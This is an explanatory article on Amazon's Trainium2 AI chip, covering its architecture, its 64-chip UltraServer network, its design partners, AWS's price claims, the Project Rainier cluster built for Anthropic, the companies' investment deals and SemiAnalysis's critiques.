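# AWS Trainium2: Amazon's AI chip and the Project Rainier cluster built for Anthropic

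## What Trainium2 is, how it works and who designed it

Trainium2 is a chip that Amazon developed for training and running large AI models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, announced it in November 2023 and has rented it out since December 2024. Customers can rent a single chip, a server with 16 chips, or a Trn2 UltraServer with 64. Project Rainier, the cluster that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, also uses Trainium2 chips.

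### Accelerators, training and inference

Trainium2 is an accelerator, a chip built to do many multiplications at once. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. An ordinary processor can do this too, but it performs far fewer multiplications at a time. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the other main accelerators.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that fill those matrices. The computer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Inference uses the finished model to produce output. For a chatbot, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

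Memory becomes the bottleneck when the chip generates the reply. Suppose one user is waiting for one token. Each parameter takes up two bytes in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The chip reads those two bytes from memory and does two operations with them, a multiplication and an addition, or one operation per byte. Trainium2 can do about 667 trillion BF16 operations a second (667 teraFLOP/s) but can read only 2.9 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 230 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Neuron Science's *Kernel Fusion and Flash Attention*, part of a tutorial series on programming Amazon's chips, gives the same threshold. With one user, more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity is idle.

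This ratio of operations to bytes is called arithmetic intensity. Operators raise it by batching, which means generating tokens for hundreds of users together so that each parameter the chip reads is used for all of them. The benefit is limited because the chip also has to store and reread a record of each conversation, and users mostly can't share those records.

The links between chips matter because large models don't fit on a single chip. A trillion parameters in BF16 take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of about twenty Trainium2 chips before any working data is added. Engineers usually split each matrix across the chips. The chips then have to combine their partial results at layer after layer of the model, and a slow link leaves all of them waiting. Memory and link speed determine how close a real job gets to a chip's advertised maximum FLOP/s.

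### From Trainium1 to Trainium2

Annapurna Labs, a company Amazon bought in 2015, designs Amazon's chips. Its previous generation, released in 2022, was Trainium1 and Inferentia2, two nearly identical chips that differed mainly in the number of link ports. Neither did well on large language models. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), a technical analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes this to weak networking, between neighbouring chips and across the cluster, and to many software bugs. Amazon used the chips for simpler jobs, such as training models that detect credit card fraud, and for inference, including some of Anthropic's.

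More than 80,000 of Amazon's earlier AI chips ran its shopping assistant, Rufus, on Prime Day in 2024. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* includes a testimonial from Ricoh, which trained a 13-billion-parameter model in eight days on 4,096 Trainium1 chips. But that is a small model by the standards of the leading labs, which were the customers Amazon wanted next.

AWS announced Trainium2 at its annual re:Invent conference in 2023, promising four times the training speed of Trainium1 and clusters of up to 100,000 chips with a combined 65 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a million teraFLOP/s). From that total, Shilov (2023), in *Amazon's Trainium2 AI Accelerator Features 96 GB of HBM, Quadruples Training Performance*, estimated about 650 teraFLOP/s per chip, which was close to the actual figure. A year later, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training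 and inference* announced that the 16-chip server was generally available and the UltraServer was in preview.

The specifications in AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* show how much changed between generations:

| | Trainium1 | Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 2 | 8 |
| Dense BF16 arithmetic | 191 teraFLOP/s | 667 teraFLOP/s |
| Dense FP8 (8-bit) arithmetic | 191 teraFLOP/s | 1,299 teraFLOP/s |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 32 GiB | 96 GiB |
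| Memory bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 2.9 TB/s |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 384 GB/s | 1,280 GB/s |
| Chips that can pool their memory | 16 | 64 |

"Dense" means the figure counts ordinary multiplications. AWS also quotes "sparse" figures, which assume that most entries in one matrix are zero, so the chip can skip them. The sparse figures are best ignored for most purposes, and AWS has published conflicting ones. Its launch post gave 5.2 petaFLOP/s (5,200 teraFLOP/s) for sparse FP8, but its technical documentation gives about 2.6 petaFLOP/s.

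### Inside the chip

A Trainium2 package holds two compute dies and four stacks of HBM, the fast memory that stores the model's parameters. Each compute die shares a thin wiring layer, called an interposer, with the two stacks next to it. The two halves of the chip communicate through the base underneath, so performance drops slightly when a core reads memory on the other half. Patel and colleagues put the package's power draw at about 500 watts.

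Each of the eight cores, which AWS calls NeuronCores, has four different engines and 28 MiB of working memory. This on-chip memory is around 20 times faster than HBM but much smaller, and software has to schedule every transfer in and out because there is no automatic cache.

Most of the arithmetic happens in the tensor engine, a grid of 128 by 128 multiplying cells known as a systolic array. One matrix sits still in the grid, one number to a cell. The other matrix streams across it, and the products add up as they pass from cell to cell. The clock speed in AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI* is 2.4 GHz, so the peak rate follows directly:

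128 × 128 cells × 2 operations × 2.4 billion cycles a second ≈ 79 teraFLOP/s

In FP8 each cell handles two pairs of numbers per cycle, which doubles the rate. (Eight cores at 79 make about 630 teraFLOP/s, slightly under the official 667. AWS's documents don't quite agree with one another here.)

The other three engines make more sense with an example. Attention is the step in which a language model works out how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. Every token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one (the softmax function), and uses the weights to average the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the result is softmax(QKᵀ)V. A core can go through it like this:

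1. Copying circuits bring 128 queries and a block of keys and values from HBM into the working memory.
2. The tensor engine multiplies the queries by the keys and writes the scores into a small separate buffer.
3. The general-purpose engine, GpSimd, blanks out the scores for later tokens, which must not influence earlier ones. It consists of eight small processors that run ordinary C code, and it exists for odd jobs like this that suit none of the specialised engines.
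4. The vector engine finds the largest score in each row. It handles operations in which one output depends on many inputs.
5. The scalar engine subtracts that maximum from every score and takes the exponential, adding up each row as it goes. Its specialty is operations with one input and one output. Subtracting the maximum changes nothing in the final weights, but it stops the exponentials from growing too large for the number format.
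6. The tensor engine multiplies the exponentials by the values. Dividing by the row totals then gives the result.

Patel and colleagues assign the whole softmax to the vector engine. The split above follows AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, which is more detailed but covers the previous generation's version of the same engines. Each engine has its own stream of instructions, so the tensor engine can start on the next block of scores while the scalar engine is still computing exponentials for the previous one.

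The software computes attention in blocks because the core's working memory is small. In the example from AWS's programming tutorial *Fused Self Attention*, 4,096 tokens produce a 32 MB score matrix, which is too big to keep on the core, while a strip for 128 queries needs only 1 MB. Without blocks, the chip would have to write the full matrix to HBM and read it back. Attention would then manage only about 62 operations per byte in Neuron Science's worked example, far short of the 230 that the chip needs. For long texts, the software keeps a running maximum and a running total for each row. When a larger score appears, it multiplies the earlier results by e^(old maximum − new maximum).

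Specialised engines save power and space, but Amazon had to fix their proportions years before anyone knew what models would look like. Patel and colleagues considered this a real risk, since some engine will always be the bottleneck while others wait. By AWS's figures, comparing 128 queries against 512 keys, with 128 numbers in each query, takes the tensor engine about 0.43 microseconds at peak speed for the two multiplications, and the scalar engine the same time for the 65,536 exponentials. With 64 numbers in each query, as in the image model in AWS's tutorial, the multiplication work halves but the number of exponentials doesn't change, so the tensor engine, the most valuable part of the chip, has to wait.

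Trainium2 also has separate cores for communication (16 or 20, depending on the AWS document). They run collective operations, such as adding up partial results from many chips and giving every chip the total. On a GPU, the same cores typically do both the computing and the communicating, so programmers have to divide them between the two. Patel and colleagues thought Amazon's arrangement much cleaner, since data can move between chips without taking resources from computation.

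### From 16 chips to 64

The basic server holds eight trays with two Trainium2 chips each, plus one tray with ordinary processors. Its 16 Trainium2 chips form a 4×4 torus, a square grid in which the last chip of every row and column links back to the first, so each chip has four neighbours. Every link is a direct wire between two chips, with no switches.

An UltraServer joins four of these servers across two racks. Each chip gets two more links, to the chips in the same position in two of the other servers, so every set of four matching chips forms a ring. This creates a 4×4×4 torus in which each chip has six neighbours. Amazon calls these links NeuronLink. The 64 chips together make up the scale-up network, the group connected closely enough to work almost as one machine.

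The speeds come from counting wires. NeuronLink uses PCIe 5.0, a standard connection that carries 32 gigabits a second per lane. A link inside a server has 32 lanes, which makes 128 gigabytes a second in each direction. A link between servers runs at half that speed. For one chip:

(4 × 128) + (2 × 64) = 640 GB/s

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* lists bandwidths of 1,024 GB/s within the server and 256 GB/s between servers. These figures are double the one-way bandwidth because AWS counts both directions.

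Data travels between UltraServers over the scale-out network, which connects thousands of servers into a cluster. AWS uses its own variety of Ethernet for this, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). EFA gives each UltraServer 12.8 terabits a second, or 25 GB/s per chip. NeuronLink's 640 GB/s per chip is 25.6 times as fast on paper, but a chip reaches that speed only by sending to all six neighbours at once. To any single neighbour in the same server, NeuronLink is about five times as fast as EFA.

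Still, the gap determines how engineers divide up a job. They put pieces of the same matrix on chips within one UltraServer, because those chips exchange results constantly. Copies of the whole model can go on different UltraServers, because they exchange data less often during training.

The weaker links in the third dimension were a compromise. The chip has a limited number of lanes, and according to Patel and colleagues there were only enough to connect 32 chips at equal speeds in every direction. They thought 64 chips with uneven links were better for large models. In a torus, data travelling between distant chips also has to pass through others, which takes up to six hops in the UltraServer and about three on average. That is fine for regular traffic between neighbours, but less suitable for models that send each token to a different "expert" part of the network, because any chip may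 need to reach any other. Neuron Science's *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI* recommends switches for such traffic.

Direct wiring also makes failures disruptive. Patel and colleagues wrote that if one chip in an UltraServer dies, all 64 stop doing useful work. The dead chip held a share of the model and also passed along other chips' data, so every ring that ran through it is broken. A spare chip elsewhere can't take its place because the wires don't reach it. If each chip were out of action 0.1% of the time (an invented figure), all 64 would be working together only about 94% of the time.

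The claim holds only for a job that spans the whole UltraServer. AWS also treats each of the four servers inside as a separate machine, so the three intact ones could in principle run smaller jobs. Broken cables are a smaller problem than broken chips because data can often take another route. The copper cables Amazon uses also last 10 to 100 times longer than optical links.

### Annapurna, Marvell, Alchip and TSMC

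Shilov credits Annapurna with designing Trainium2, while SemiAnalysis calls it a Marvell design. Both can be right, because chip design has a front end, which settles what the circuits do, and a back end, which turns them into a physical layout that a factory can make. Cloud companies often do the front end themselves and hire a specialist for the back end. For Trainium2, Amazon hired Marvell, an American semiconductor company. TSMC of Taiwan made the chip on its N5 process and supplied the packaging technology that joins the dies to their memory.

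Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that Amazon's partner Marvell took far too long on Trainium2 and had trouble designing the interposer, so Alchip, a Taiwanese design firm, had to step in to produce a working package. Amazon then had the two firms compete for Trainium3. Marvell proposed moving the input and output circuits onto a separate die, and lost. Alchip got the back end and the package, while Annapurna kept the front end. A few days after the SemiAnalysis article, Cody Acree, an analyst at the investment firm Benchmark, declared a "high degree of conviction" that Marvell had also lost Trainium4, Barchart reported.

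Marvell gives a different account. In December 2024, the month Trainium2 went on general release, Marvell (2024) announced a five-year agreement with AWS covering several product generations, including custom AI chips, and AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, praised the collaboration. A year later, after the reports of lost work, Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, told CNBC, "We didn't lose any business," as quoted in Tiger Newspress' *Marvell Technology Rebounds 2.5% as CEO Denies Loss of Amazon and Microsoft* (2025). Futurum Group's *Marvell Q3 FY 2026 Posts Record Revenue, Higher Data Center Outlook* reports that the company had also told investors it held purchase orders through the following year for its main 3-nanometre custom accelerator and expected a smooth move to the next generation. Some analysts sided with Marvell, including Harlan Sur of JPMorgan, who did not believe that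 Amazon had taken its business elsewhere, Sherwood News reported.

Murphy's and SemiAnalysis's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Murphy was talking about orders and SemiAnalysis mostly about who did the design work. If Trainium3, a 3-nanometre chip, is the one behind Marvell's purchase orders, then Marvell kept some paid role in it. Marvell probably didn't lose the work entirely in that case, but it could still have lost the lead on the design. The account of the delays and the botched interposer rests on SemiAnalysis's word, and Murphy's denial doesn't address it. The year between Trainium2's announcement and its general release is consistent with that account, but Amazon may also just have announced the chip early.

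## Amazon and Anthropic's case for the chip

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, promotes Trainium mainly on cost. In Amazon's April 2026 announcement that it was extending its partnership with Anthropic, he credited the chips with "high performance at significantly lower cost for customers". Anthropic put more emphasis on getting enough computing power quickly. Its revenue had more than tripled in under four months, to an annual rate above $30 billion, and it admitted that the growth had made Claude less reliable at peak hours. Amazon also says that Anthropic's engineers help shape the chips to suit the most advanced models.

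### The price claim

At the launch in December 2024, AWS advertised 30–40% better price-performance than its P5e and P5en instances (servers, or parts of servers, that customers rent), which use Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation GPU. The comparison did not include Blackwell, the generation Nvidia was already replacing Hopper with.

Jassy gave a vaguer figure in the 2026 letter to shareholders, writing that Trainium2 "had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs", according to the extract Amazon published. He didn't name the GPUs, but the past tense and the word "comparable" suggest he meant Hopper again.

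Price-performance means work done per dollar. If it is 30% better, the same job costs 23% less, because 1/1.3 is about 0.77. If it is 40% better, the job costs 29% less.

AWS named no workload for its comparison, and neither AWS nor Jassy described a test that an outsider could repeat. The H200 has a peak rate of 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and a peak memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, so Trainium2 has about 67% of its arithmetic throughput and 60% of its memory bandwidth. At those peak rates, Trainium2 would have to rent for about 52% of the H200's price to do 30% more work per dollar on a job limited by arithmetic, or 46% on a job limited by memory bandwidth. Real software reaches a different fraction of the peak on each chip, so a customer's actual gain could be well above or below 30%.

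Amazon also sets the prices of both Trainium2 and the H200 servers it rents out, so it could widen the price gap by charging more for the GPUs. Amazon does save money by using its own chips, because it avoids the profit margin it pays Nvidia on every GPU. Jassy expects Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending once it reaches full scale, but Amazon decides how much of that saving to pass on to customers.

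Jassy also cited demand for Trainium2, which had "largely sold out". But Jassy wrote that AWS didn't have enough capacity to serve everyone who wanted it, and customers in a shortage take whatever is available. Selling out therefore shows only that customers found the chip usable at its price, not that it beats a GPU. Jassy's stronger evidence was the precedent of Graviton, the general-purpose processor Amazon launched in 2018 to compete with Intel's. Of the thousand largest customers of AWS's computing service, 98% now use Graviton. However, moving an ordinary program to a new processor is usually much easier than moving a large model to a new accelerator.

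### Project Rainier

Amazon announced Project Rainier in December 2024. By late October 2025 the cluster was running with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Amazon stressed that this had taken less than a year, and that Rainier gave Anthropic more than five times the computing power behind its previous models.

Construction began before the announcement. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the main site, near New Carlisle, Indiana, through satellite images, regulatory filings and press reports. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and reports seven buildings running by late June 2025. Going from land clearing to a working cluster therefore took about 16 months, which is slower than Amazon's framing suggests but still fast.

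The size of the cluster follows from the chip's specifications:

500,000 chips × 667 teraFLOP/s ≈ 333 exaFLOP/s

500,000 chips ÷ 64 ≈ 7,800 UltraServers

7,800 UltraServers × 48 kW ≈ 375 MW

The first line is a peak rate for BF16, about five times the 65 exaFLOP/s that AWS promised for its largest Trainium2 clusters in 2023. The 48 kW is a rough allowance: 64 chips at about 500 watts each come to 32 kW, and the ordinary processors, network equipment and fans take the rest. (Amazon wrote of connecting "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, which would need at least 1.28 million chips. That doesn't fit its own count.)

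Epoch AI estimates that the seven buildings have 398 MW of power capacity and 300,000 "H100-equivalents" of computing capacity. This unit compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, at which one H100, Nvidia's first Hopper GPU, matches about 1.5 Trainium2 chips. The estimate therefore corresponds to some 457,000 Trainium2 chips, close to AWS's "nearly 500,000". The two power estimates differ by 6%. The agreement is reassuring, but the two calculations aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI also used AWS's chip count to confirm which buildings were running.

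The site has grown a great deal since then, by Epoch AI's estimates:

| Date | Buildings in use | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 1–32 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 |

The later dates could easily be wrong by a few months. Epoch AI can see roofs, generators and cooling equipment from above, but not whether the servers inside are switched on, so it mostly assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. It allowed longer for buildings 17 and 18 because satellite images from June 2026 showed equipment around them still under construction.

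Some of the site's chips may be Trainium3. Epoch AI lists Trainium2 as the site's chip, but its estimate for buildings 17 and 18 works out to about 1,040 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with roughly 750 for the first 16 buildings. The higher ratio matches Epoch AI's projection for buildings 19 to 32, which it bases on Trainium3. Trainium2 is therefore probably used only in the first 16 buildings.

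SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025), following a CNBC report, describes a plan to add 23 buildings to the first seven, bringing the finished campus to more than 2.2 GW. Epoch AI's 1.9 GW figure covers only the computing equipment. The two figures are compatible if the 2.2 GW includes cooling and other overheads.

Amazon responds to concerns about water by saying that the site relies mostly on outside air for cooling. It plans to use no cooling water there from October to March, and to use it for only a few hours on an average day in the other six months. AWS's data centres use an average of 0.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, less than half the industry's 0.375. At that rate, a site running at a steady 1 GW would use about 1.3 billion litres a year. New Carlisle may well need less per kilowatt-hour because its winters are cold, but its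 total water and power use also depends on its size.

### Counting the chips

News reports have often run together the chips in Indiana, the chips that Anthropic uses and the chips that Amazon has delivered to everyone.

In an October 2025 interview quoted by Epoch AI, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said there were about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana. Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than a million by the end of that year, for training and inference combined, and Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 that it was using over a million. Amazon reported 1.4 million chips "landed" for all customers by February 2026.

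Amazon's forecast of a million chips was about the chips running Claude, wherever they were. That figure caused most of the confusion. SiliconANGLE took it as the number that the Indiana buildings would soon hold, and Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) took it as the future size of Project Rainier.

The name "Rainier" is imprecise. Amazon says the project spans multiple data centres in the United States and calls the Indiana campus "one of the Project Rainier sites". But Garman's figure for Indiana was the same as Amazon's figure for all of Rainier, so nearly all of the working cluster must have been in Indiana in October 2025.

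By the following spring, the mistaken reports may have become roughly true. Epoch AI's estimate for the first sixteen buildings converts to about 1.05 million Trainium2 chips. But in February 2026, Amazon still gave Rainier's size as "500,000+", when Epoch AI's estimate for Indiana alone converted to more than 700,000. Amazon may have been repeating an old number, or the newer buildings may have filled up more slowly than Epoch AI assumed.

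Anthropic's million chips are around 70% of the 1.4 million. The comparison is a little rough because the counts are two months apart and some of Anthropic's chips may be serving Claude to other companies through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. But no other customer can have had nearly as many, so Trainium2's record at scale largely reflects how it worked for Anthropic.

### What Anthropic runs, and its part in the design

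Anthropic uses its Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude" and calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider for "mission-critical workloads". In its April 2026 announcement, it didn't say how the chips were divided between training and inference, or which Claude models it had trained on them. Using a million chips mostly for inference would be good evidence that Trainium2 is economical for that work, but much weaker evidence that it suits the largest training runs, in which thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks.

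Anthropic also rents Google's and Nvidia's chips. It has spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable kind of chip, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which cites the company's share-offering documents. Anthropic's choice of Trainium2 is more informative than most customers' would be because Anthropic can compare the alternatives on its own work. It is also one of the few companies with enough at stake to pay for adapting its software to each kind of chip.

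Amazon says its chip designers at Annapurna Labs are in contact with Anthropic's engineers almost daily, on matters from "low-level optimization work" to the architecture of future chips. Low-level optimisation typically means writing kernels, the small programs that tell each of the chip's engines what to do and when to move data. Trainium2 depends on this more than most processors do because it has no automatic cache. A kernel that keeps the tensor engine supplied with data gets more work from the same chip, and a gain of a few percent across a million chips is equivalent to adding tens of thousands more.

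Anthropic's feedback on the chip's architecture could be even more valuable, because a company that trains leading models has a better idea than most of which engine will slow down the others.

However, Anthropic can't have had much influence on Trainium2's hardware. Amazon first invested in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2023, and AWS announced Trainium2 that November. The main design decisions must have been made long before then. Amazon itself refers to "future Trainium chips" and "next-generation chip design". Anthropic's contribution to Trainium2 was probably mostly to software and to finding problems that appeared at scale. Any changes it made to the silicon would show up in Trainium3 and Trainium4.

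Amazon says that the collaboration benefits its other customers too. This is plausible for hardware, since everyone rents the same chips. It is less obvious for kernels, which Anthropic can keep to itself, and a chip tuned to Claude may not suit a model with a different structure. The collaboration also carries a risk for Anthropic, because Amazon's Nova models compete with Claude. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its cloud suppliers could learn things about its operations that "could inform their competitive strategies". Daily conversations about how Claude trains seem like an obvious way for that to happen.

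### The investments and the ten-year agreement

Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic in instalments, buying convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. It had committed the full sum by late 2024 but recorded the payments from the third quarter of 2023 through the fourth quarter of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

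In the much larger agreement of April 2026, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years and secured up to 5 GW of new capacity, with nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 due by the end of 2026. New Carlisle can't account for most of that nearly 1 GW, because Epoch AI estimates that it added only about 410 MW between December 2025 and October 2026, less than a third of it after the agreement. Amazon immediately invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones. It invested $5 billion of that in the same quarter, which brought its total to $18 billion and left $15 billion available.

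Anthropic's filings for its share offering, which it made public in October 2026, gave firmer terms than the earlier round number. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article on the amended filing, explains that Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

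The $110 billion is the minimum Anthropic will spend for up to 5 GW of capacity. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion for about 1 GW. At that rate, 5 GW would cost about $190 billion to build, before Amazon paid for electricity or made any profit. Anthropic will therefore either spend far more than the minimum or get far less than 5 GW.

The agreement also covers Trainium3, Trainium4 and Amazon's general-purpose processors, with an option on later chips, so it does not commit Anthropic to Trainium2 in particular. Jassy puts the useful life of AI chips at five or six years, so most Trainium2 chips will probably be out of service well before the contract ends. Anthropic's willingness to sign after using Trainium2 at scale still counts in the chip's favour, because a company that had found it unworkable would be very unlikely to commit to its successors until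 2036.

It is harder to judge how far Amazon's investment bought that loyalty. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Amazon's remaining funding depends on milestones that involve computing capacity, but the amounts are blacked out in the published contracts. Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, that covers only 30% of Anthropic's minimum spending, so Anthropic's use of the chips can't simply be a way of returning Amazon's money.

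Amazon's shares in Anthropic complicate the price claim more. At the offering in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company in non-voting stock, worth about $161 billion, and would hold 23.6% if all its notes became shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It can convert notes only while its stake is at or below 12%. The stake is worth more than the ten-year minimum, which gives Amazon a reason to offer Anthropic cheap computing even where the chip alone wouldn't justify the price.

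## SemiAnalysis's criticisms and how its verdict changed

Amazon and Anthropic both gain if Trainium2 does well, so outside judgements of the chip are especially useful. SemiAnalysis published a detailed assessment in December 2024 and has revised it several times since. The firm makes the first part of its reports free, keeps the rest for subscribers, and sells forecasts and cost models to investors, cloud companies and AI labs. In *Amazon’s AI Resurgence*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) boasted that the shares of one company in Trainium's supply chain had risen 73% since the firm highlighted it to institutional clients. They also wrote that all the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) trust its data-centre forecasts, which would presumably make Amazon a customer. Because people invest based on what SemiAnalysis writes, the firm has an incentive to be accurate, but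 also to make striking claims.

### The criticisms of December 2024

Patel and colleagues thought Trainium2 was a big improvement on Trainium1 and expected Amazon to become competitive eventually. But they called Trainium2 "not a proven 'training' chip" and predicted that most of the chips would be used for inference.

Nine months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still considered Trainium2 "largely unproven" but had changed their minds about its use. They now believed that Google's chips handled most of Anthropic's inference, and that Amazon was finishing three campuses, totaling more than 1.3 GW, solely for Anthropic's training. Chen and Patel (2026) reported in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that by October 2026 Anthropic was using both Trainium2 and Trainium3 for production inference and for reinforcement learning "rollouts".

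In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Producing rollouts is inference, even though the purpose is training, so the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 may both have been partly right. Amazon also relies on the chips for other inference. AWS's marketing chief, Julia White, told The Information that Trainium powers a majority of Bedrock. But Bedrock's customers don't choose the chip, so this is evidence only of Amazon's confidence in Trainium.

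Chen and Patel's list doesn't include pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and Anthropic hasn't said which stages of training it runs on Trainium2. The "unproven" label is therefore out of date for inference and rollouts, but harder to dismiss for the largest training runs.

Patel and colleagues also saw no major customer besides Anthropic, though they expected the data company Databricks to become the second-largest outside user for inference. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis still described Anthropic as the only large external user, but Amazon has signed others since.

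### Software problems and repairs

SemiAnalysis's complaint about software was more specific. Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch normally runs each operation when the program reaches it, so a researcher can stop anywhere and inspect the numbers. Trainium used an add-on called PyTorch/XLA, which recorded the operations in a graph and ran them only when the program needed a result.

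A compiler can optimise a whole graph better than a single operation. This is harder when the program's next step depends on a number the chip hasn't computed yet, such as when the program must stop once the error falls below a threshold. Patel and colleagues wrote that PyTorch/XLA worked for simple models but produced many bugs in complicated ones, and that recording hundreds of thousands of operations was slow. Meta's engineers do most of the work on PyTorch, but Meta made little use of PyTorch/XLA, so AWS and Google had to find and fix the bugs.

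Anthropic could work around these problems because its engineers write low-level code directly for the chip, which few other companies can do. AWS had begun to offer its kernel language, NKI, and beta support for JAX, a framework that suits Trainium's design better, but neither helped a researcher with an existing PyTorch program.

In December 2025 AWS announced a replacement that runs PyTorch in the ordinary way. In principle, a researcher can move a program from an Nvidia GPU by changing "cuda" to "neuron" where the code selects a device. Chen and Patel reported that their firm's engineers had used it on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and liked it, but had run into a couple of bugs and found it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem", meaning Nvidia's software.

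Hand-written code also remains faster than the new PyTorch software. According to AWS figures for Trainium3, which Patel and colleagues published in December 2025, the PyTorch software reached 43% of the chip's peak BF16 speed when training ordinary dense models, compared with about 60% for hand-written kernels. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, the PyTorch software reached 20–30% and hand-written kernels reached 40% or more. A team without kernel specialists would therefore get about 70% of an expert team's speed on dense models, and perhaps half to three quarters on mixture-of-experts models.

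One of SemiAnalysis's software criticisms was wrong. Patel and colleagues wrote that Amazon's communication library lacked "all-to-all", an operation in which every chip sends different data to every other chip and on which mixture-of-experts models depend. They based this on a request that had been open in AWS's issue tracker since October 2022. After the article came out, AWS closed the request and explained that the library had supported all-to-all for a year, and SemiAnalysis added a note to the article. Trainium2's torus network still isn't well suited to running all-to-all quickly. Amazon added switches to Trainium3's scale-up network, which SemiAnalysis thought performed better on mixture-of-experts models.

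### 400,000 chips as one machine

SemiAnalysis expected Project Rainier to have 400,000 Trainium2 chips and doubted that Anthropic could use them together for one training run. In such a run, many copies of the model each process different text and calculate adjustments to the parameters. An operation called all-reduce then combines the adjustments, and normally every copy waits for the result before it continues.

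Suppose each round takes 10 seconds of computing and 1 second of combining (invented figures). With twice as many chips, the computing takes 5 seconds but the combining still takes 1, so the job runs 1.8 times as fast. With eight times as many chips, it runs only 4.9 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that doesn't shrink limits the benefit of adding hardware. This limit matters more for slower chips, because a cluster needs more of them to reach the same total speed.

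Patel and colleagues concluded that Anthropic would need big advances in asynchronous training, in which copies of the model don't wait for one another. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis still rated EFA, the network that would carry the all-reduce, behind Nvidia's InfiniBand and several other networks, although it thought the newest version had improved. Anthropic's later success with inference and rollouts doesn't show whether it needs those advances for training, because both workloads consist of many separate requests.

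The same article contains a claim that 400,000 Trainium2 chips have less raw computing power than 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s. At peak BF16 rates:

400,000 × 667 teraFLOP/s ≈ 267 exaFLOP/s

100,000 × 2,500 teraFLOP/s = 250 exaFLOP/s

On these numbers, Trainium2 is 7% ahead. The claim is correct only if each GB200 counts as two GPUs. Nvidia uses the name for a module with two GPUs and an ordinary processor, and 100,000 of those would reach 500 exaFLOP/s, nearly twice the Trainium2 total. But elsewhere in the article, SemiAnalysis gave the GB200 about 640 tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices), which is the number in one GPU. Either the firm switched units or the claim was slightly wrong. If a GB200 is one GPU, the two clusters are practically tied, since a 7% difference in peak speed is small compared with the differences that software makes.

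### Memory bandwidth per dollar

By September 2025, SemiAnalysis had a better explanation of why Anthropic wanted the chip. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called Trainium2 "inferior on all fronts" by its specifications, but found it competitive on memory bandwidth once they took cost into account. The comparison below uses their figures for one chip and for the full scale-up system, which is a Trn2 UltraServer for Amazon and a GB200 NVL72 rack for Nvidia. (They gave Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per chip as 3.85 times, but their own numbers make it 3.75.)

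| | Trainium2 | GB200 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 arithmetic per chip | 667 teraFLOP/s | 2,500 teraFLOP/s | 3.75× |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 2.9 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 2.8× |
| Chips in the system | 64 | 72 | 1.1× |
| BF16 arithmetic per system | 42.7 petaFLOP/s | 180 petaFLOP/s | 4.2× |
| Memory bandwidth per system | 186 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 3.1× |

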